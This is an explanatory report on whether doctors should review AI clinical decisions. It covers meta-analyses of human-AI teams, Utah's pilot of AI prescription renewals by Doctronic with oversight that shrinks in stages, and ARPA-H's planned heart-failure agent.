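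A doctor reviewing an AI's plan can change the outcome only by disagreeing with it. If the AI is right more often than the doctor, then when they disagree and one of them is right, it is more often the AI. Review can still help if doctors know when to trust their own judgment, but that gets harder as the AI's mistakes become rarer. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI were right 99.9% of the time, doctors' corrections would be more likely to add errors than to remove them.

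The essay's main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay also cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

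The paper gives two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when people know it is more accurate than their own judgement. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is loss of skill, since doctors who rely on AI for a task may become worse at doing and checking it themselves. The paper also cites chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers alone but by 2017 no longer did.

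*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

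The essay also cites the Stanford insulin trial, but the trial's voice assistant followed rules that clinicians had approved, so the trial provides little evidence about AI that works without doctors. It supports having doctors approve the protocol instead of each dose.

### The authors' caveats and interests

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that some recent studies still found doctors as good as AI or better. They accept that language models can behave unpredictably under deliberately difficult tests and that surgery, childbirth and other physical work will need people. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They forecast that AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" medical workflows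 by 2030.

They set aside a less favourable meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* summarises that analysis, which found that AI was right 52.1% of the time and was 15.8 percentage points less accurate than expert doctors. The age of the models is a good reason to discount the analysis, but they themselves rely on 106 experiments that are also old, published from January 2020 to June 2023.

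Two of the four authors could profit if health systems accept their argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in both Curai and OpenAI. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, replied to critics of these interests that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal by someone without such interests, provided the journal held essays on drugs and devices to the same standard. He finds the central claim plausible but sees little use in arguing about what AI might do in the future.

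### The case for keeping a doctor involved

The AMA uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist doctors. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, says AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". In August 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that makes doctors responsible for weighing evidence and competing risks and for fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

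John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, defended this position in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. He doesn't think performing a diagnostic test is the same as practising medicine, and he doubts that people in an emergency department with chest pain want a language model to treat them. He thinks a program could beat doctors at all five of the essay's tasks and still not do a doctor's job.

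Robert Wachter, a doctor who wrote *A Giant Leap*, a book on AI in healthcare, predicts that the best care will come from doctors who use AI and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". In an interview with Health Populi (2026), he says he hopes AI will take over the typing and form-filling that distract doctors from patients. He also says that patients will be better informed, and that doctors may welcome or resent this, depending partly on their training. The *JAMA* essay disputes that AI-aided doctors give the best care, and neither side can yet support its prediction with long-term results.

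In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws a more testable objection from medicine's experience of quality improvement. For decades, hospitals have measured whether staff follow particular steps, such as ordering the recommended test. Some of those steps improve patients' health, but others became standard measures despite weak evidence. Studies of AI mostly score similar steps, often with simulated patients. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which AI support improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of treatments that failed.

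His objection weakens the claim that AI alone gives better care. It applies equally to the claim that a doctor's review improves care, because the Kenyan clinicians were working with AI and their patients did no better. Both arrangements need trials that measure patient outcomes. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics and blames the shortage of such studies on unsettled rules on regulation, liability and payment.

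### What the team experiments measured

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It reports differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, to make different tests comparable. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. When the AI alone outperformed people alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

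When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In another task, identifying birds from photographs, AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

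The essay reports this finding correctly, but most of the experiments were unlike a doctor approving a plan for chronic illness. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of answers. In open-ended tasks, which are closer to writing a treatment plan, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85% of AI drafts revised by doctors got a high score for medical validity, compared with 65% of explanations by doctors alone and 53% by AI alone.

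Participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that a typical one was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no information on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where people were told the correct answers. People and AI together tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its advice, but the evidence is tentative because no study compared people with and without this feedback.

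A doctor who works with the same agent for years could learn where it tends to go wrong, though how quickly depends on the disease. The doctor can see the effect of a basal insulin dose the next morning, but one who overrules an agent about a statin may never find out whether that was the right decision, since most patients would stay well either way.

New models have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

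The same analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, although it can't show that the division was the cause. A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, found that giving AI to 227 radiologists did not raise their average accuracy, because they gave its advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Rajpurkar would let AI handle the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. AI would still get some of its confident cases wrong, so somebody would have to check a sample of them.

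### How review can help or harm

Suppose an agent at a kidney clinic proposes 1,000 changes to patients' medicines, and a doctor reviews every one. Review removes errors when the doctor catches and corrects a bad proposal, and adds errors when the doctor spoils a good one. If e is the share of proposals that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones the doctor corrects, and s the share of good ones the doctor spoils, then:

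share wrong after review = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × s

The invented figures below assume that the doctor spoils 3% of good proposals.

| Wrong proposals before review | Share the doctor corrects | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong proposals after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| 100 | 20% | 80 | 27 | 107 |
| 20 | 60% | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 | 29 | 29 |

A numerical example illustrates the *JAMA* argument. When an agent gets 100 proposals wrong and the doctor's review adds 27 new errors, review helps if the doctor corrects 60% of the agent's errors and harms if the doctor corrects only 20%. The break-even point is 27%. With a better agent that makes only 20 errors, review leaves more wrong proposals than before even if the doctor catches every one, because the doctor still adds more than 20 new errors.

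But the result depends heavily on the 3% of good proposals that the doctor spoils. If the doctor spoiled only 0.5%, perhaps because the clinic asked for a second opinion before any override, they would add about 5 errors. Correcting 60% of the better agent's 20 errors would leave 8, for a total of about 13 wrong proposals. A clinic that adopts a more accurate agent should therefore pay more attention to how often doctors overrule it without good reason.

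Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. Suppose 2 of the 20 wrong proposals would raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level, and the doctor stops both but orders 29 unnecessary repeat tests. There are more errors than before, but the patients are safer. A doctor could also reduce the number of errors but make patients less safe, by correcting small faults and introducing a dangerous dose.

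The g-AMIE results don't fit directly into this formula, because the raters judged whether diagnoses got better or worse, not whether they were right or wrong. Still, 4 improvements and 13 declines look more like the table's rows where review harms than those where it helps. A hospital would need to measure these rates for its own doctors and agent.

### Attention, time and skill

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output without enough checking, reduces the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to overrule a program too readily, increases the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects or makes worse. The same doctor could show both, for instance by approving routine prescriptions too quickly and overruling the agent too often in their own specialty.

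*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals made less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no AI. People also deferred to AI more when its advice was harder to check. That is a concern for long-term care, where checking one dose may mean reading months of blood tests and letters from several clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that even doctors trained in how AI works followed some wrong advice. But most studies of this problem are small or artificial, and nobody knows how large the effect is in ordinary practice.

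*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. Specialists received a chatbot's report before seeing the patient, and the researchers found no sign that they copied the chatbot's assessments into their own notes. These doctors still had to examine the patient and write a plan themselves, whereas a doctor who approves an agent's plan can finish with one click.

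Time pressure makes this worse. Reading 1,000 proposals takes about 83 hours at five minutes each and about 17 hours at one minute each. If the faster reading cut the share of errors caught from 60% to 20%, the doctor in the example would go from removing 33 errors overall to adding 7. Doctors also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. A doctor who reads 20 proposals a day from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time will see, on average, one error every two and a half working days.

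A high approval rate doesn't show whether anyone is checking. The Shanghai doctors who accepted almost all of the software's insulin recommendations may have examined each one and agreed, or they may have come to expect the software to be right. A clinic could find out by occasionally adding test proposals with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as long as none could reach a real patient.

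The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors check the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Finding growths on a screen is also different from managing medicines. If doctors lose skill at management reasoning, they will become worse at reviewing agents' plans just as they rely on agents more. They will also be less prepared for a cyberattack or power cut, when hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI, as Emanuel agrees.

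People and AI together can do better than standard care in some tasks when researchers design and test the whole process. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two doctors, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the doctors added anything.

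### Review for accuracy and review for responsibility

People disagree partly because there are two different reasons for asking a doctor to approve an agent's plan. The first is to catch errors, and approval fails at this if the doctor introduces more errors than they remove. The second is to give the patient a professional who has accepted the decision, can explain it and is accountable for it. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE partly for the second reason, because the law in many countries treats individual diagnosis and treatment as work for licensed professionals. A doctor can take on that responsibility without being more accurate than the agent, but needs enough time and information to understand the plan.

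When doctors approve an agent's plan without a realistic chance of finding its mistakes, they take the blame for those mistakes and the patient gets little protection. Proposals to license AI agents are meant to address this by changing who is responsible. Utah's prescription pilot withdraws doctors' review in stages. Emanuel and his co-authors also list liability among the problems that health systems must solve before AI can work alone.

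The two purposes can also conflict when researchers decide what counts as an error. Suppose an agent, following NICE's guideline, proposes a statin for the 58-year-old man. He considers the benefit and decides he doesn't want a daily tablet, so his doctor removes it from the plan. A test that scores agreement with the guideline will count the doctor's change as making the plan worse. In care that depends on patients' goals, some of the proposals counted as "spoiled" will be ones that doctors changed because patients wanted them to.

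A doctor's review is most useful when the doctor knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking her tablets or now wants to become pregnant. Doctors rarely have that advantage in written test cases, because they and the AI read the same complete description. In the Stanford insulin trial, clinicians used their knowledge to set and adjust each patient's protocol instead of checking daily doses.

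## Prescription renewals without a doctor in Utah

Utah has begun to test letting an AI agent renew prescriptions with less review by doctors. Since December 2025, patients in the state have been able to renew prescriptions for long-term illnesses through a chatbot made by the company Doctronic. For now, the company's doctors approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In later phases, the software is meant to send renewals itself, and doctors would review them afterwards or not at all.

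A renewal continues a drug that a clinician has already chosen, at the same dose, but it is also a chance to check that the drug still suits the patient. A woman who takes a blood pressure tablet for twenty years needs about 80 renewals of 90 days each, and any of them may go through without that check.

### How Utah set its licensing rules aside

American states decide who may prescribe drugs, and software can't hold a medical licence. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can offer companies a "regulatory mitigation agreement", a temporary exemption from particular rules during a supervised trial. The agency that regulates the field must also take part in any agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according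 to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*.

Doctronic already ran a free health chatbot and sold video appointments with doctors for $39. It proposed prescription renewals as a first step towards handling more routine care. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although its title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

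Under the agreement, Doctronic's AI may send renewal authorisations directly to Utah pharmacists, and the state's licensing division will not treat this as unlicensed practice. The division also promises not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI, as long as the doctor serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, the doctor named on a renewal might therefore never have read it.

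An injured patient can still sue, and Doctronic must follow every federal law and any state law that the agreement doesn't waive. The agreement exempts the AI from the usual requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients, although the company must log each decision for review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that wants the pilot suspended, warns that patients harmed by AI may struggle to get the records they need to find out what happened.

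### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Her doctor has retired, and she has a week of tablets left. Her renewal would go like this:

1. Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with an AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain. She must acknowledge this before she continues.
2. She creates a free account, and an outside company verifies her identity. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, patients confirm their identity and location again for every renewal.
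3. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and her name, and compares the name with her identity.
4. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor gets the case.
5. The chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new illnesses. It also asks about her other medicines and any blood tests that are due.
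6. The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds no problem, it recommends or sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If her case is complicated, the information conflicts or her symptoms suggest harm from the drug, it escalates to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a doctor. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

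The questions are sensible, and a hurried clinic might skip some of them. But most of the answers depend on what the patient knows, and she may not have measured her blood pressure for a year. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure it before handing over lisinopril, whereas Doctronic's AI can't.

The state's own analysis, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), acknowledges that the Surescripts data lack information found in a full health record. It calls the data a "fill record" and the full health record a "clinical narrative". The full record might show falling kidney function, a series of low blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a hospital letter that stopped the drug. The old prescription could still look active in the pharmacy data.

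Unlike the Stanford insulin assistant, Doctronic uses a language model to assess the answers, and no clinician who knows the woman has decided in advance when she should stop taking lisinopril.

### Which drugs the AI can renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers, thyroid hormone and vitamin E. It excludes controlled substances and injections such as insulin. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing Politico, adds that the pilot excludes drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and pain management. The list includes ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen, so the pain management exclusion presumably means opioids.

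The list includes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, although the state's memo argues that missing health records matter less because the list leaves such drugs out. They include metformin, which doctors avoid when kidney function is very poor; spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels; and levothyroxine, whose dose depends on thyroid tests. Elsewhere, the memo names kidney, electrolyte and thyroid tests among the results that make a renewal decision better informed.

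Some drugs on the original list carried more immediate dangers. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, can itself disturb the heart's rhythm.

Patients paid $4 per renewal at launch, a fee Doctronic described as temporary. The company also took out malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

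### A review that shrinks in stages

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every AI renewal decision, before a prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every AI renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Press reports describe these rules differently. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. With nine classes on the list, that would be 2,250 prescriptions, a much stricter test than the 250 patients in the signed agreement.

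The list has 192 drugs, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug. Doctors would see many renewals for common drugs and perhaps none for some others. Even if they found no dangerous renewals among the 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure things such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but its benchmark lists set no minimum scores. The state has said the company must show consistent safety before moving to phase two. The pilot was still in phase one in August. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, says doctors still had to approve every renewal.

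### Results from the first five months

The state published early results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports them as percentages and cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give these numbers:

| What happened | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
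| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and the second was satisfied | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor was satisfied | 22 |
| AI escalated the case, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated the case, and the doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. When the AI recommended a renewal, the first doctor agreed 91% of the time, and at least one of the two doctors agreed 97% of the time. Utah officials conclude in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

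The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 that the first approved. But a request for more information doesn't mean that a renewal would have harmed the patient.

A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the woman forgets to mention that a hospital stopped her lisinopril, and the pharmacy data don't show it, the AI and both doctors may all wrongly approve the renewal, and their agreement can't reveal the error. In a letter to Utah's medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026) raises the related objection that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It calls for independent studies that also count the clinically important problems the AI misses.

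After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These findings are reassuring about sudden, obvious harm, but slower harm could go unreported because a patient whose kidneys gradually get worse may never connect the damage with a renewal several months earlier. Outside testers also found ways someone might manipulate the system, though the state judged that its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

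The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It has since begun an independent evaluation.

Officials describe the AI's caution as a good sign. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save patients some needless delays, but the AI would have to distinguish the 87 needless escalations from the 193 justified ones. If, for example, looser settings led it to approve 60 of the needless escalations and 20 of the justified ones, questionable renewals would rise from 22 to 42.

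In phase one, a doctor can stop questionable renewals. In phase three, most would go straight to the pharmacy. If 3% of renewals were questionable, that would be 30 of every 1,000, and a 10% sample would catch about three of them. By the time a doctor reviewed those three, the patients could have been taking the drug for weeks.

### What the 99.2% figure measures

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent care telehealth consultations, whose authors include the company's two founders, Oskowitz and Matt Pavelle. According to the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, the AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2%.

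The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases but the plans differed in only 4, so in at least 91 cases the plans counted as aligned even though the diagnoses didn't match. This can be reasonable, since two kinds of viral infection may both call for rest and fluids. It may also mean that the standard for alignment was easy to meet. The proposal doesn't explain who judged the plans or how different they had to be to count as a mismatch.

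Experts reviewed the cases in which the AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses, and judged the AI better in 36.1% of them, or about 34 cases. The proposal omits how often they preferred the clinician.

Even a flawless result from urgent care would be weak evidence about renewals. An urgent care patient usually has a new problem, such as a cough or a rash, and needs a diagnosis and a short course of treatment. In a renewal, the diagnosis is normally settled, and the clinician has to find out whether the drug still works, whether it is doing harm and whether a test is overdue. Public Citizen likewise objects that companies validate such systems with their own studies, in settings unlike those where patients will use them.

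High agreement is also easier to reach when most cases are straightforward. In the pilot, a program that renewed every prescription would have matched the first doctor in about 74% of cases, assuming the doctors would have renewed the prescriptions they thought the AI had escalated needlessly. The AI did better, at 85%, but the comparison shows that little of this agreement came from hard decisions.

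### Missed doses and missed checks

The best argument for the pilot is that a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug she needs. The state's memo cites estimates that link missed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. In Utah, about 22% of adults have no primary care provider. Doctronic cites survey data in which new patients in large American cities waited an average of about 26 days for an appointment (Medical Economics, 2026).

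Easier renewals could prevent only part of this harm. People also stop taking a drug because of side effects or cost, or because they forget or no longer want it. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription, but his examples include patients who can't afford the medicine, and a $4 renewal doesn't lower its price.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagrees, arguing in its letter to the state that each renewal requires a clinician to look for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose if necessary and make sure that the drug still works. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians adds that a doctor may discover during a refill request that an illness has got worse.

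Both sides have a point about the woman on lisinopril. If she runs out, her blood pressure will probably rise again. But if she has become dizzy and started to fall, renewing her prescription for another 90 days could be a mistake. The chatbot may catch this if it asks about dizziness and she mentions it.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memo, a covering clinician in primary care often works through a queue of ordinary renewal requests with limited review of recent tests, but precise national data on how closely clinicians look are scarce. Doctronic also claims in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. Utah limits these refills to 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

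The British study by Normand and colleagues indirectly supports the memo's account, because most of its patients had a medication problem that ordinary NHS care had not fixed. Such problems are probably less common among patients with simpler treatment.

According to the memo, these comparisons are limited because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine her. The pilot also covers chronic illness, where a long record matters most. A fair test would assign similar patients to AI renewals or ordinary ones and count the days without medicine, the overdue tests and the drugs that should have been stopped. The pilot has no such comparison group, so it can't settle the argument between the company and the board.

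### The medical board's protest

The board sent its letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, on 20 April 2026 and called for an immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that practising clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still checking every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. This reply addresses the risk in phase one, but the pilot is meant to find out whether the doctor's check can end.

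In a memo two weeks later, the office considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's health record to renew a prescription. Under the strictest option, Doctronic could renew only if it retrieved the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The office rejected this option, partly because many people have no regular doctor. But those people could have taken the appointment, so the rule would mainly have excluded patients who declined it. The office preferred that Doctronic recommend both retrieving the record and taking the appointment, and note why patients refuse.

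The memo proposed removing flecainide and setting stricter rules for some other drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned operations, and send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients on these drugs would also need recent laboratory results and a doctor's visit after about 90 days, then one every six months. People taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. With rules like these, Doctronic would work more like an agent under a protocol, at least for the riskier drugs.

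The board did not get the suspension it sought, but its criticism led to changes in the pilot. The board and the office now have a joint working group. The state's slides list one drug as removed and clearer procedures for some others, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs had been removed by November.

### More pilots, and a federal regulator that stays out

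Utah has approved further experiments. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. August AI would renew medicines for long-term illnesses and needs written approval before it reduces human oversight.

Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's can write a patient's first prescription for a drug. It began on 5 October 2026 with eight topical acne treatments. The patient scans her face with an app, and the software rates the acne and chooses a treatment. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, check the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after the AI has sent them, and then review a sample of at least 10% each month. Nolla met the medical board before it got permission, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the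 reviews. The AI has more freedom than in the renewal pilot, but the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

Doctronic has also held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes for relaxing rules, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho are preparing bills to license medical AI, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press report.

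The FDA could still intervene, because a state cannot waive federal law. In January, the agency declined to take a position and told Politico that the matter was outside its remit. By July, it had signalled that it did not plan to step in, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Insider reports that the FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot. Public Citizen cites several legal scholars who think software like Doctronic's is probably a medical device and needs federal review.

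Oddly, UpDoc's rule-based insulin product has FDA clearance, but Doctronic's language model, which evaluates renewals for nearly 200 drugs, does not. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Politico that the state handles matters under its own authority and leaves the rest to the FDA.

### Who does what

| Question | Phase one | Phase three |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The patient and the clinician who first prescribed the drug | The same people, perhaps years earlier |
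| Who proposes? | The patient asks, and the AI recommends renewal or escalates | The patient asks, and the AI decides or escalates |
| Who approves? | A Doctronic doctor | Nobody, unless the AI, patient or pharmacist asks for a doctor |
| Who acts? | The pharmacist dispenses the drug, and the patient takes it | The same |
| Who watches the result? | The patient, the AI at the next renewal, and a clinician at occasional visits | The same, plus a doctor who reads a sample |
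| Who answers for harm? | Possibly the reviewing doctor, the company or both | Probably the company, though courts have not decided |

The patient's goal gets little attention at either stage. The AI asks whether the drug works, but it cannot change the plan, so a patient who would rather take fewer tablets has to find a clinician. The clinician who set the goal may have retired or may not know that the AI renewed the prescription.

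Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a memo, the state objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement. The state wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for claims about renewals. Later slides list changes to the terms to clarify liability.

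Insurance can pay a claim only after someone establishes who was responsible. Courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, according to Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

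## ADVOCATE, the US programme to build a heart failure agent

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, is funding the development of an AI agent for patients with heart failure through its ADVOCATE programme. The agent will need the FDA's authorisation, whereas Utah waived its own licensing rules to let an agent renew prescriptions without the FDA's involvement. ARPA-H opened the programme to applicants in January 2026 and chose six teams later that year. Three are building competing agents, one is building a second AI system to supervise them, and two will test them in health systems. The work has only just begun, so the abilities described in ARPA-H's documents are goals.

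### Why heart failure

More than 6 million Americans have heart failure, and nearly half of patients die within five years of diagnosis, according to Tempus (2026), one of the companies ARPA-H chose. Effective drugs exist, but fewer than 25% of patients receive all the care that guidelines recommend.

One reason is that the treatment is laborious. Clinicians often have to adjust four kinds of drug together, and one blood test can change the plan for more than one of them. Earlier titration trials suggest that much of this adjustment can happen at home.

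Patients also get worse at home. Fluid can build up over several days until a patient's ankles swell and she becomes breathless lying down. If her next appointment is a month away, she may end up in the emergency department before then. An agent that asks about her weight and breathing every day could detect the buildup sooner.

Nearly half of US counties, mostly rural and thinly populated ones, have no cardiologist. Far fewer than half of Americans live in these counties, but those who do may have to drive a long way for each change of dose.

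Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, also had a regulatory reason for choosing heart failure. He explains in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the FDA can't authorise "an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. Low-risk health software often falls into a regulatory grey area. ARPA-H wanted a product that the FDA clearly regulates, so that the two agencies could set a precedent for others.

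The programme originally also covered people who had had a heart attack. Apadula, in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, reports that an amendment later narrowed the patient-facing agent to heart failure. The target group still includes people with two conditions, according to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. In heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. With preserved ejection fraction, that share is normal or nearly so, but the heart fills poorly. The four-drug treatment is for reduced ejection fraction, and the evidence for some of those drugs is weaker when ejection fraction is preserved. An agent that misread an old heart scan could therefore spend months raising doses of drugs that do the patient little good.

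### What the agent would do alone

A doctor would "prescribe" the agent to a patient, who could then reach it at any hour. It would read the patient's health record and collect data from devices such as a scale, a blood pressure cuff or a watch. According to its *ADVOCATE* programme page, ARPA-H wants agents that it can trust to autonomously change appointments, medicines, diet and exercise. Warraich wants the agent to handle what a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as increasing a drug's dose or working out whether heart failure is causing a patient's symptoms.

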